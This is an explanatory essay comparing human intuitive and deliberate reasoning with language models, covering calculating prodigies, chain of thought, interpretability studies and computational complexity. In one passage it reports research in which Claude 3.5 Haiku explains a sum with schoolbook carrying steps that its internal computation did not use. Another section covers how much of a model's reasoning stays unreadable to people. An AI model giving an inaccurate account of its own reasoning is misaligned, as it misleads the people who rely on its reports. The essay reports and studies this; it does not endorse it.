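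A study of Viera tested how an expert handles problems that don't fit his usual method. The University of Sussex's *Maths experts are “made, not born”, Sussex study shows* (2013) describes how neuroscientists scanned him with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) while he solved familiar and unfamiliar problems. He got more than 90% of the familiar problems right and 80% of the unfamiliar ones, and he was slightly slower on the unfamiliar ones. Viera said he had to add a step to turn an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one. While he solved the unfamiliar problems, the scans showed marked connectivity in the front of the brain, which is involved in decision making.

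This is roughly what the composition claim predicts. Viera has fast responses to certain problems, and when none applies, he has to build a slower procedure that leads back to one of them. But the headline goes further than the study. Scanning one man after years of practice can't show that someone with less talent would have reached the same level, and a co-author said that the paper wasn't meant to settle the debate about practice and innate ability.

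### Do savants have access to a hidden calculator?

Savants are people with an exceptional skill in one area, usually alongside autism or another developmental disorder. In 1999 Allan Snyder and John Mitchell proposed that savants can access mental processing that other people can't. On this hypothesis, all brains rapidly process raw information in ways that include something like arithmetic, but most people are aware only of the finished result, such as a recognised object. If this is right, everyone's brain can calculate quickly, and mental arithmetic is slow because most people can't use that ability.

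*Where do Savant Skills Come From?*, by the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman in Scientific American, reviews some of the evidence. Snyder and his colleagues used magnetic pulses to suppress part of the left side of the brain in university students, and had some success in making their proofreading and artistic style more like those of savants. Other researchers found that a few patients with dementia became skilled at realistic painting as parts of the left side of their brains degenerated. These findings suggest that one process can hold back another. But neither finding involves calculation, and people could proofread better just by paying more attention to letters and less to meaning.

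Kaufman argues that savants learn their skills like anyone else, except that much of the learning is unconscious and their unusual brains make it easier. Calendars are full of patterns that someone could pick up through hours of study. For example, January and October start on the same weekday except in leap years, and the calendar repeats every 28 years with a few exceptions. Calendar savants' response times and errors suggest that they use these patterns.

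His best example is a musician known as NP, who had autism and a verbal IQ of 62. NP could play an unfamiliar piano piece with a clear melody almost perfectly after hearing it no more than four times. None of the professional pianists the researchers tested did half as well. An atonal piece had fewer notes, but NP was still making mistakes on the third attempt and gave up in distress, while a professional could by then play the first 12 bars without error. If NP had direct access to the raw sound, the atonal piece should have been at least as easy. His failure makes more sense if he had learned the usual patterns of tonal music and relied on them.

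Some savants can also explain their methods. *Veridical mapping in savant abilities, absolute pitch, and synesthesia* describes an autistic man, FC, who adds large numbers by treating them as seconds. For 1,728 + 2,932, he adds 28 minutes 48 seconds to 48 minutes 52 seconds, gets 1 hour 17 minutes 40 seconds, and converts this back to 4,660. The method is unusual, but it has intermediate steps like any other. Viera, who isn't autistic, names the weekday for a given date as savants do, and teaches other people his system. Learning seems to explain these cases better, although it doesn't explain why some people learn so much faster than others.

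### Kasparov and a thirtieth of a brain

Moravec estimated that the world chess champion Garry Kasparov applied his brain's capacity to chess with an efficiency of about 1/30. He put the capacity of the whole brain at 100 trillion calculations per second. To get that figure, he compared the retina with computer vision programs that detect edges and motion, concluded that it does a billion calculations per second, and multiplied by 100,000 because the brain is that much larger. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, had special chips that worked out chess moves as fast as a computer doing about 3 trillion calculations per second. If Kasparov played about as well as Deep Blue, he was getting the equivalent of 3 trillion out of 100 trillion, or roughly 1/30.

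This assumes that the rest of the brain computes as much for its size as the retina does. It also assumes that Kasparov needed as much useful computation as Deep Blue to play equally well. That is doubtful, because Deep Blue searched enormous numbers of moves, while human masters rely much more on recognising positions. If a better program played at the same level on a tenth of the hardware, the same reasoning would lower Kasparov's efficiency to 1/300, though nothing about him had changed. Moravec also argues in the other direction, that 1/30 is a plausible figure for Kasparov and therefore supports his estimate for the whole brain. This support is weak because nobody has measured Kasparov's efficiency independently.

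Moravec estimates that people do general-purpose calculation at less than one instruction per second. Even if we credit Shukla with eight, he uses less than a ten-trillionth of the capacity that Moravec attributes to the brain. The estimate for the brain could be wrong by a factor of a thousand and the difference between chess and arithmetic would still be huge, which fits the emulation argument.

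### Is the human limit flexible or firm?

The prodigies' records suggest that the bottleneck may come from habits and methods that people could change. The record for multiplying ten pairs of eight-digit numbers fell from 13 minutes in 2006 to 2 minutes 42 seconds in 2019 and 2 minutes 35 seconds in 2024. Human neurons can't have become five times faster in 18 years. More people may have started competing, which would improve the record even if nobody's methods did, but the new record-holders still have human brains. So ordinary adults do arithmetic well below the maximum speed their neurons allow.

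A lot of the improvement probably comes from better steps, though, rather than faster ones. At the 5 bits per second that researchers estimated for people choosing among lamps, the 1,306 bits in Timms's count would take more than four minutes, so Shukla can't be making a fresh choice of that kind for each operation. He may be recalling larger facts, overlapping some operations, or retrieving practised facts much faster than people make unpractised choices. The records time only whole sets of problems, so we can't tell which.

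The opposite inference, that the bottleneck is firm, seems right for humans, but we can't tell from prodigies whether it would also hold for a machine organised like a brain but with faster parts. Shukla practises for five or six hours a day, and he is perhaps eight times faster than an adult with a pencil but 12 million times slower than a computer from 1997. Writing at four digits per second would account for only about 4 of his 15.5 seconds. It seems safe to say that practice won't bring human arithmetic anywhere near the speed of a machine. But this could be because neurons are slow or because the brain's organisation is unsuited to arithmetic, and prodigies can't show which, since they have the same kind of neurons and the same basic organisation as everyone else.

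One calculator is enough to prove that a human brain can multiply at Shukla's speed, but a handful of people who chose to compete can't show what practice would do for a typical person. *Neuroenhancement of High-Level Cognition* describes a champion, G.M., who had competed for more than 25 years and also scored above the 99.9th percentile in tests of reasoning and mental speed. Either could explain his success. In one event at a 2024 competition, according to World Mental Calculation's *Memoriad 2024* (2024), the winner had started more than 50 years earlier, but 13-year-olds came second and third, so years of experience can't fully explain success. For rarer skills, there are hardly any people to study. *Benchmarking the human brain against computational architectures* (2023) found only four expert calculators who could split very large numbers into their prime factors.

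Arithmetic is also unusually easy to train for, because the same few facts and methods work for every problem. A surprise task at the 2024 World Cup shows how much specific training matters. Competitors had ten minutes to answer questions that each involved subtracting one product of two five-digit numbers from another. Each question takes 50 digit products, fewer than the 64 in an eight-digit multiplication, yet only two people got as many as two questions right. Those two had come 9th and joint 23rd in the standard multiplication event. Shukla still had the highest total across the five surprise tasks, so some of his skill carries over to unfamiliar arithmetic, but the competition didn't test whether it carries over to other kinds of reasoning.

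## Do language models have the same two layers?

A forward pass takes the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, each transforming the output of the one before. A harder problem doesn't get more layers, and the network can't go back and try again within the same pass. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, compare a forward pass to Type 1 processing. They compare a chain of thought to Type 2 processing, because the model can use it much as people use a notepad for problems they can't hold in their heads.

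One of the three ways a model can multiply 47 by 86 is to answer at once, which means writing the leading digit first. The answer is 4,042, the sum of 3,760 (47 × 80) and 282 (47 × 6), and its first digit depends on a carry that starts in the tens column. There, 6 + 8 makes 14, and the carried 1 turns the 9 in the hundreds column into a 10, which turns the 3 in front into a 4. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) reports that language models doing addition look only one digit ahead for carries, and make mistakes when a carry starts further along. A model with this limitation would get 7 + 2 = 9 for the hundreds column, miss the carry and start its answer with a 3.

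If the model writes out its steps, it can add the 3,760 and the 282 column by column from the right, as a child does on paper. This might take 50 tokens, and therefore 50 forward passes, rather than the handful needed to give only the answer.

The third way is to use a calculator. The model writes a short request containing the two numbers, in a format that a program outside the model recognises. That program multiplies them on an ordinary processor and inserts the result, 4,042, into the text. The model then reads the result and copies it into its answer.

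The first two ways use the same network and differ only in how many times it runs. The composition claim, that explicit reasoning is built out of fast operations, is therefore true of a chain of thought by construction, whereas the evidence for it in people comes largely from introspection. The fast layer could still work quite differently from human intuition, or some of the step-by-step reasoning could happen inside a single pass.

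### Intuitive errors in successive models

Hagendorff and colleagues prepared 150 puzzles that each invite a particular wrong answer. Some were versions of the puzzle about the bat and the ball. In another, a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and the question is how long it takes to fill half the cave. The tempting answer is 30 days, but the right answer is 59. The researchers gave the puzzles to OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and gave a few to each of 455 people.

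| Who answered | Correct | Tempting but wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003 version) | 5% | 80% |
| The same model, told to use algebra | 28% | 29% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 96% | 0% |
| The same model, told not to explain | 88% | 10% |

The earliest models mostly gave answers that made no sense, such as "a lot". Human-like errors appeared once the models were good enough to follow the puzzle, and largely disappeared with ChatGPT, which usually wrote out its reasoning without being told to. Telling the GPT-3 model to use algebra made these errors far less frequent, as the analogy predicts, although the model often made other mistakes in the algebra.

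GPT-4 got 88% of the puzzles right without writing out any steps, so its fast layer had become good enough to solve most of them by itself. That is harder to fit into a simple account in which the fast layer makes mistakes and the slow one corrects them. Examples had a similar effect on the GPT-3 model. When the researchers showed it seven solved puzzles about doubling before a new one, its accuracy rose from 12% to 92%, still without written reasoning. The improvement looks similar to what people gain from practice.

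The similarity is weak evidence for a shared mechanism, though. Language models learn from text that people wrote, including many of their mistakes and many explanations of famous puzzles. The researchers wrote new versions of the puzzles so that the models couldn't recite an answer, but a model could still have learned a pattern such as "subtract one from the total". Like the question about boxers and technicians, these puzzles take only a step or two to solve. GPT-4 already got 96% right, so they are of little use for measuring newer models.

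### How a model adds 36 and 59

Researchers can go beyond comparing answers by looking inside the network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. They built a version of the model in which 30 million "features" replaced parts of the network. Each feature responds to something fairly specific, such as numbers ending in 6. They then traced which features influenced which others as the model produced an answer, and checked the result by suppressing features in the original model.

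When Haiku added 36 and 59, it used two paths at once. One estimated the sum at somewhere near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using what amounts to a memorised table in which 6 plus 9 ends in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the answer Haiku gave.

The researchers then asked Haiku how it had reached its answer. It said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is how schools teach addition, but the tracing found no such steps. Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add in a different way. People do something similar when they justify their choices in the four-card task.

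This mismatch shouldn't be generalized to every chain of thought. Haiku explained its answer after giving it, so the explanation couldn't affect the answer. Steps that a model writes before its answer may leave out much of what happened in each pass, but they can still help the model reach that answer.

Haiku also carried out some steps in sequence without writing them down. Given (4 + 5) × 3, it computed 9 internally and used that to get 27. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it first identified Texas, then Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the answer changed to Sacramento. The method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published their best cases. We therefore know that a forward pass can contain a chain of steps, but not how often it does.

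### A workspace inside the forward pass

Evans and Stanovich define Type 2 processing by its need for working memory. If a forward pass contained something like working memory, it would be wrong to compare the whole pass to Type 1 processing. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, argue that a forward pass does contain something like this. They studied several of Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5, and compared their findings to global workspace theory, which holds that a few items at a time become available to many separate processes in the brain.

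At each layer and each position in the text, the network holds a long list of numbers, *h*. The last layer's list determines the next token. To find out which words an earlier list disposes the model to produce, the researchers calculated for each layer ℓ

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ).

The derivative measures how much a small change at layer ℓ would alter the last layer, at the same position or a later one. Averaging it over 1,000 texts gives J(ℓ) and removes most of what is peculiar to any single text. The Jacobian lens multiplies the list at layer ℓ by J(ℓ) and converts the result into a ranking of words the model is ready to use, even if it never writes them.

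The readouts often include an intermediate step that the model leaves unstated. When Sonnet 4.5 had to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the word "spider" appeared in the middle layers. Replacing the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with one unstated step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The readouts from the larger Opus 4.5 showed the steps of (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in order. The number 21 reached the top of the ranking about 70% of the way through the layers, 42 a little later, and 49 only near the end.

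Other processing doesn't depend on these words. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In a broader test, they removed the ten most active workspace directions at each position. The model could still judge sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about facts, but it could hardly answer questions with an unspoken intermediate step. On school maths problems, removing the directions did much less damage when the model wrote out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results that the workspace would otherwise have held.

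These workspaces are small. While Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, its workspace held only about six of them at a time, and a single layer held only one or two. Six is close to psychologists' estimates of the limits of human working memory, but the number depends on how high a word must rank to count and on combining the layers, so the match may be a coincidence. Models also had trouble working through several steps of arithmetic internally while keeping another idea in mind, which is a more telling similarity.

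A language model can look back at the numbers it calculated at any earlier position in the text, unlike a person who forgets the 3,760. Its workspace can therefore be small without losing much.

The measurements have several weaknesses, most of which Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. The lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, and some readouts make no sense. It shows which concepts are present but not how they relate. Swaps of small numbers often failed, so models may do some arithmetic outside the workspace. The researchers can't predict which tasks will need the workspace, and if they call a task automatic because the model does it without the workspace, the finding that automatic tasks don't need it is circular. The model's layers also run only once, in a fixed order, while signals in the brain circulate and can keep a thought going.

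The work received some expert scrutiny. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces invited responses, including one by the neuroscientists who developed the neural version of the theory. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, say that the report was still changing, partly in response to their questions, while they corresponded with one of the researchers.

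Gurnee and colleagues suggest that learning systems converge on a workspace under the right computational pressures. That would support the generality claim (that any general reasoner needs a second layer). But language models learn from the writing of people who, if the theory is right, have workspaces, so brains and models aren't independent cases. It is safer to conclude that the two types of processing don't correspond neatly to the forward pass and the chain of thought, because a single pass seems to include some of each.

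### How many steps fit into one pass

Suppose several tram lines of equal length leave a central station and never meet again. You get a shuffled list of pairs of neighbouring stops and the name of one terminus, and have to say which stop comes first on the way there from the station. The easiest method is to work back from the terminus, one neighbouring stop at a time, until you reach the station. Each lookup depends on the last, and the lines look alike from the station, so there is no obvious shortcut.

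*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) used an abstract version of this puzzle to measure how many steps models can plan without writing any down. A tiny network trained from scratch managed three steps. OpenAI's vastly larger GPT-4o managed five after special training. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, managed seven when it was shown some examples and its written reasoning was switched off.

Even these figures overstate what the models could do reliably, because a model passed if it did detectably better than guessing. When models failed on longer lines, they usually named a later stop on the right line instead of the first, as if they had followed the route back from the terminus and stopped too early. After very brief training in writing the route down, models solved puzzles of 20 steps, the longest in the test.

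Written steps help enormously, but a shortage of layers doesn't fully explain why, since extra layers didn't help the tiny network. In earlier work by other researchers, small networks trained on a mixture of easy and hard puzzles solved ones of at least 15 steps in a single pass, almost without error. Xu and colleagues trained each network on puzzles of only one length and rewarded only the final answer, so it had to learn the whole method at once. The ceiling they found mostly reflects the difficulty of discovering the method during training. Better training could therefore move more reasoning into the fast layer, up to whatever a fixed number of layers can compute. The ceiling might be lower for problems that call for several different operations, because this puzzle repeats a single simple one.

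### Reasoning without words

When a model writes out its reasoning, each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits (2¹⁷ is 131,072), whereas the list of numbers inside the network has thousands of entries. Researchers have therefore tried to let models reason in those numbers directly. In continuous latent reasoning, the model feeds its internal list back in as the next input instead of turning it into a token. In a looped network, the text goes through the same layers several times before the model produces a token.

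Coconut is a well-known system of the first kind. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) examines the unwritten steps of a trained version on puzzles with a chain of four links. In a model that wrote out its reasoning, the favoured answer moved along the chain one link at a time. Coconut already favoured the final answer at the first step and showed no sign of working through the links in between. Removing the unwritten steps turned a right answer into a wrong one in only 17 of 500 puzzles. Small networks with two or four layers did progress along the chain, but those with eight or twelve did not, possibly because they could already reach the answer in a single pass, without the extra steps.

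Newer designs do better by staying closer to written reasoning. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) presents a method that was more accurate than the other latent methods in every test and much faster than a written chain of thought. It also avoids a problem with loops, whose usual training method took about ten times as much compute at only ten steps. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a looped network with blocks of blank positions between the question and the answer, where each block stands for one step of a written solution. The division into steps still comes from solutions written by people or by a model.

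Even a successful method would still have to do dependent steps in order. If each unwritten step takes another run through the network, it takes about as long as writing a token, and the model saves time only by needing fewer steps. Thinking States reports that giving Coconut more unwritten steps improved its accuracy modestly, while its running time approached that of a written chain of thought.

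*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes measuring a model's longest chain of operations that doesn't pass through anything a person can read. Operations that can happen at the same time count only once, so a tiny network with two layers of four units has a depth of 9. For an ordinary language model, the count restarts whenever it writes a token.

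With other designs, the result depends on whether people can interpret the model's intermediate steps. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts many tokens together and then revises the draft over several rounds. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), the model's opaque depth is at most about 608,000 operations if nobody can interpret what passes between the rounds, which is 28.6 times that of a comparable ordinary model. If people can interpret it, the ratio falls to 1.1.

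Some reports suggest that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, uses a looped network. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) cites a statement by OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki that Astra's computation is less than twice as deep as GPT-4's. It also estimates that Astra could be two or three times as deep as the company's previous models, since those may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4. If so, Astra can do somewhat more in each pass than its predecessors, but it still has to write things down to reason at length.

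### Handing the sum to the processor

The analogy with people seems to break down because the kind of hardware that runs a language model can also work as a calculator. Nobody can assign 47 × 86 to a group of neurons and get the exact product, even though neurons do far more complicated things all the time. A language model that answers from its network has a similar limitation. To produce a token, it does roughly two arithmetic operations for each of its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. A model with 10 billion parameters therefore does about 20 billion nearly exact multiplications and additions, and may still get 47 × 86 wrong. As with the brain in the emulation argument, the hardware does far more work than the multiplication requires. But the same kind of hardware can also multiply the two numbers directly, search through chess positions, or check every line in a formal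 proof.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, discussed such advantages in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, written in 2002 and published in 2007. He pointed out that computer programs don't get bored by repetition or make the mistakes people make when they are distracted or run out of short-term memory. They also carry out long series of simple steps much faster than human deliberation does, and even faster than neurons, which he put at about 200 cycles per second. People can also configure the programs however they like.

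Yudkowsky did not assume that an AI would inherit all this. He thought a real AI would no more be a computer program than a person is a cell. Language models support his caution, since they run on exact arithmetic but still make mistakes when carrying digits. He suggested that an AI might separate deliberate and automatic thought less sharply. It could run a simple line of deliberation in a stripped-down, faster form, or build new programs into its own thinking. He compared this to Garry Kasparov connecting his brain to a computer and writing search programs that fed into his intuitive perception of the chessboard.

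Present-day tool use is less closely integrated than that. The result comes back as text, so the model is more like Kasparov typing a position into a computer and reading the reply, which people can do too. The obvious objection to the calculator argument is that the calculator's user still has to decide what to calculate, enter it and interpret the result, and a language model does all of this through the same token-by-token process as before.

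Suppose a model produces a token every 10 milliseconds (real speeds vary a lot). Working out 47 × 86 in 50 tokens takes half a second. Calling a calculator might take 10 tokens for the request and 5 for the answer, or 0.15 seconds, plus about a billionth of a second for the multiplication. The answer arrives only about three times sooner, even though the multiplication itself is hundreds of millions of times faster.

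The gain grows with the amount of exact work done between the request and the reply. Writing out the 127 operations of an eight-digit multiplication takes over six seconds at five tokens each, while a calculator call with one token per digit takes perhaps 0.4 seconds. A model might take a few seconds to write a short program that searches a billion chess positions, but going through them in its chain of thought would take almost four months, even at one token each.

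Choosing what to compute can also be fast. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in text that wasn't about arithmetic. In one case, Haiku had to fill in the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. It added the volume number to the journal's approximate founding year and got 1995. It selected addition in a single forward pass, without any written reasoning.

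The objection is much stronger when the problem is unfamiliar. A processor can search a billion positions only after someone has specified what a position is and what makes one good. A proof checker can confirm a finished proof almost at once, but neither a mathematician nor a model can use it to decide which theorem is worth proving. In the supplier example, a calculator multiplies the numbers quickly, but the model first has to work out that the calculation requires a price and that 86 is the right one.

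## How much reasoning must be done one step after another?

Suppose 500 people have to add up 1,000 numbers. In the first round, each person adds two of them, which leaves 500 totals. In the second, 250 people add those totals in pairs. The list keeps halving until the tenth round gives the answer. Someone working alone would need 999 rounds, one for each addition, but the serial depth, meaning the number of rounds that must happen one after another, is only 10. If there are enough people, doubling the list adds one round.

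Now suppose the task is to square a number 1,000 times, each time dividing the result by a fixed number, the modulus, and keeping only the remainder. With a modulus of 77 and a starting number of 2, the first two squarings give 4 and 16. The third gives 256, which leaves a remainder of 25. The fourth gives 625, which leaves 9. Helpers could share out the digit products within one squaring, but nobody can start a squaring until the one before it is finished, so adding more helpers hardly speeds up the task.

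This small example does have a short cut. After 9 comes 81, which leaves 4 again, so the remainders repeat every four squarings and the thousandth is 9. Mathematicians can predict such cycles from the factors of the modulus, here 7 and 11. But if the modulus is a 600-digit product of two secret primes, nobody knows a practical way to find the factors or any other short cut. Cryptographers rely on this to make puzzles that should take a set time to solve, however many computers work on them. Someone who knew the primes could get the result of a billion squarings with about 3,000 multiplications, which would save as much time as using a processor 300,000 times faster.

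### Problems that many processors can share

Computer scientists describe this contrast with two classes of problems. P contains the problems that a step-by-step computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. NC contains the problems that many processors can solve together in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of log *n*. Adding a list of numbers is in NC. The number of rounds is log₂ of the list's length, rounded up, so 1,000 numbers take 10 rounds and a million take 20.

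NC also requires the number of processors to stay below a fixed power of *n*. Without this limit the distinction would mean little, because a large enough table can replace almost any chain of steps. For the modulus of 77, a table of 77 entries would give the result of 1,000 squarings in one lookup, but a 600-digit modulus would need a table of about 10⁶⁰⁰ entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

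Every problem in NC is also in P, since one processor can do the work of many by taking their jobs in turn. Nobody has proved that the two classes differ, but the main reason to think they do is a group of problems called P-complete. A parallel computer can quickly translate any problem in P into a P-complete one, so a fast parallel method for a single P-complete problem would provide one for everything in P. Researchers have identified many P-complete problems and found no such method for any of them. The standard example is working out a logic circuit's output from its gates, their connections and the inputs. It is easy to go through the gates in order, but hard to see how anyone could know the last gate's output without working through the earlier ones.

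Nobody has shown that repeated squaring is P-complete, so the belief that it has no parallel short cut is a separate conjecture.

### Why a forward pass is shallow and a chain of thought is not

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰ in a single forward pass, because its number of layers is fixed. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of a fixed depth can solve it for inputs of any size *n*, using fewer gates than some fixed power of *n*. Besides the usual logic gates, these circuits may contain majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1.

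Each layer of the network mostly calculates weighted sums and comparisons. A circuit of this kind can do those in a fixed number of stages, so a network with a fixed number of layers needs only a fixed circuit depth. The proof assumes that each number inside the network has only about log *n* bits when the text has *n* tokens, too few for one number to store the whole text. This is reasonable, since real models use 16 or 32 bits per number. Earlier proofs that transformers can compute anything computable assumed unlimited precision.

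TC⁰ includes multiplying and dividing numbers of any length. With majority gates, even adding up a long list takes a fixed number of stages instead of log₂ *n* rounds. A large enough network could therefore multiply 47 by 86 in one forward pass, so the theorem doesn't explain a model's failure to do it. But if TC⁰ is smaller than P, as nearly everyone in the field believes, no network of fixed depth can solve every case of a P-complete problem.

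The theorem is about inputs that keep growing, as Merrill and Sabharwal point out, and it doesn't rule out anything for small ones. In the tram-line puzzle, for instance, models reached their limit because the method was hard to learn, long before they ran out of layers. Merrill and Sabharwal also suggest, more speculatively, that the theorem's limit comes with the property that made transformers successful. A transformer can process all the positions in a text at once, which makes it practical to train on enormous amounts of writing, and any equally parallel design would probably be equally shallow.

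Writing tokens adds depth to a model's computation, because the model can read back an intermediate result and apply all its layers to it again. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer of fixed depth that writes *T* tokens can simulate any circuit with *T* gates. Each token records the output of one gate, which the transformer computes by looking up the gate's two inputs and combining them.

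Merrill and Sabharwal showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that a chain whose length grows with log *n* adds little, while one that grows in proportion to *n* helps with sequential problems. Short chains add little because a parallel circuit can try every possible one at once. If each token carries one bit, there are only *n* different chains of log₂ *n* tokens, but 2ⁿ chains of *n* tokens.

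Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on tasks of both kinds. In one, the network had to work out where one of five objects ends up after a long series of rearrangements. Without written steps it was right about 20% of the time, no better than guessing, but with them it did well. To check whether the written steps helped only by giving the network more information during training, the researchers trained other networks to predict the same intermediate results without reading them back. Those networks didn't solve the problem. With written steps, a single-layer network could also learn repeated squaring, but the moduli were primes below 1,000, so a shortcut existed and this wasn't quite the hard version of the problem.

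### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, argue that these limits affect much of what people want AI to do. Their hypothesis is that more parallel computation won't be enough for reasoning, decision-making and predicting systems that change over time, and that progress on these requires more serial computation. They call a problem inherently serial if it lies outside NC. (They use a differently named class, TC, but it contains the same problems.)

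One of their examples is sudoku. In an easy puzzle, several people could fill in different squares at the same time, but in a hard one, most squares can't be filled in until others have been. Another example is balls bouncing around a box. A formula gives the position of a single ball after ten seconds, but with five balls, each collision determines which collisions come next, so they have to be worked out in order. Physicists have shown that idealised billiard balls can imitate any computer, so a general shortcut for predicting them would be a shortcut for every computation.

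The argument about reasoning is similar. Solving a school maths problem means calculating one quantity from others through a series of additions and multiplications. This resembles working out the output of a circuit whose gates add and multiply, a task that is P-complete. Liu and colleagues conclude that answering maths questions is probably inherently serial, and they expect the same of harder questions where finding the right approach is also difficult.

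Liu and colleagues take their practical evidence from other researchers' experiments. In one, a network learned to control a simulated human body, and doubling the number of layers from 4 to 8 worked better than making each layer 16 times as wide. Programs that play the board game Hex improve when they search further before each move, and language models improve when they write out their reasoning. In an essay that accompanies the paper, Liu and colleagues describe many of the field's advances as ways of getting more serial computation, though they admit that not all of them fit. A list of successes chosen afterwards is weak support for such a broad hypothesis. Searching further in Hex also adds a lot of work that several processors could share, so that result doesn't isolate the effect of serial depth.

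They also prove that taking more steps doesn't always add depth. Image generators usually use diffusion, which starts with random noise and refines the whole picture over many rounds. If the refining network is limited to TC⁰ and well trained, even unlimited rounds don't let it solve problems outside TC⁰, provided the answer doesn't become more complex as the problem grows. This is because the result settles after a limited number of rounds. When such a model fills in all the squares of a sudoku together, it tends to produce plausible-looking grids that break the rules. It does much better if it fills in the squares it is most confident about first.

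None of this shows that everyday reasoning needs many steps in sequence. P-completeness is about the hardest cases as problems grow, whereas a family working out whether it can afford a holiday might need six sums in a row. That calculation needs at most six steps in sequence, even if no parallel method exists for maths questions in general. Liu and colleagues accept that a parallel method may cover most cases that come up in practice, and they don't measure how many sequential steps ordinary reasoning needs.

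An inexact answer is also often enough. Nobody can predict where every molecule in a room will be in ten seconds, but physicists can work out the temperature and pressure without tracking any of them. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives a similar example from a class of problems thought to be harder than those in P. Finding the shortest tour of many cities seems infeasible in the worst case, yet by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible.

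A third gap, which Liu and colleagues also acknowledge, is that for problems harder than P, the total amount of computation matters more than its depth. If a mathematician doesn't know which of a thousand approaches will lead to a proof, a thousand mathematicians can try one each. The steps of the successful approach must still be done in order, but that might be the shorter part of the job.

### One long chain or many short ones

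Researchers can test how much the length of a chain of thought matters by giving a model a fixed number of tokens and comparing one long chain with many short ones. They can combine the short ones by majority vote or use a checker to pick out a correct answer. A vote helps only if the chains do better than chance. On a yes-or-no question, if each chain is independently right 60% of the time, a majority vote of 101 chains is right about 98% of the time. If each is right 50% of the time, so is the vote, and if each is right 40% of the time, the vote is nearly always wrong.

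Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, designed mazes in which short chains do especially badly. Each maze consists of two separate copies of the same network of paths, and the model has to say which of two exits is in the same copy as the start. The first junction offers three ways on. Every later one offers four, including one that leads back. Small transformers trained on examples of the shortest route could not see far enough ahead to choose, so they had to guess at every junction. In a maze with five junctions, the chance of guessing the whole route is

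1/3 × (1/4)⁴ = 1/768.

In practice, these transformers never found a valid route through the five-junction mazes in a single attempt. Others, trained to write down every point they visited, including dead ends, solved all of these mazes. In smaller mazes, the researchers generated many short chains and had a checker look for a valid route. The success rate rose in line with the odds, so each extra junction quadruples the number of short chains needed.

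A simpler puzzle shows why reasoning can require a minimum number of steps. Suppose you have a shuffled list of neighbouring stops on two separate tram lines of length 100, and must work out which of two termini is on the same line as a third. If each step of reasoning looks up the neighbours of one stop, 99 steps are always enough. Mirtaheri and colleagues proved that with 49 or fewer, the chance of being right is exactly one half. The proof simplifies by assuming that chains of thought work by such lookups, but reasoning models tested on the puzzle also needed chains of a minimum length before voting among their answers helped.

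On the mazes, three open models with 32 billion parameters each needed about 1,000 tokens to do noticeably better than guessing, and used many of those tokens to describe their plan. Once the reasoning chains were long enough, using extra tokens for more chains helped more than using them to make each chain longer. The researchers limit their conclusions to this kind of task.

Some of the small transformers also learned from their own successful attempts. On mazes with three junctions, the share of valid routes rose from 21% to 92% after four rounds of this training, and the chains became longer. The models had originally learned to write down a direct route, which they couldn't plan, but they switched to a longer method made of easier steps.

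On ordinary maths problems, too, sequential reasoning often does better than parallel attempts. In *L1* (2025), Aggarwal and Welleck trained models to control the length of their reasoning. With the same number of tokens, majority voting was almost always worse than a longer chain, though it sometimes still improved accuracy by more than 10%. This is the main evidence about language models that Liu and colleagues cite. In *The Sequential Edge* (2025), Sharma and Chopra tested five open models on three sets of difficult problems. Attempts that built on earlier ones beat a vote among independent attempts in 95.6% of the combinations they tried, by up to 46.7%.

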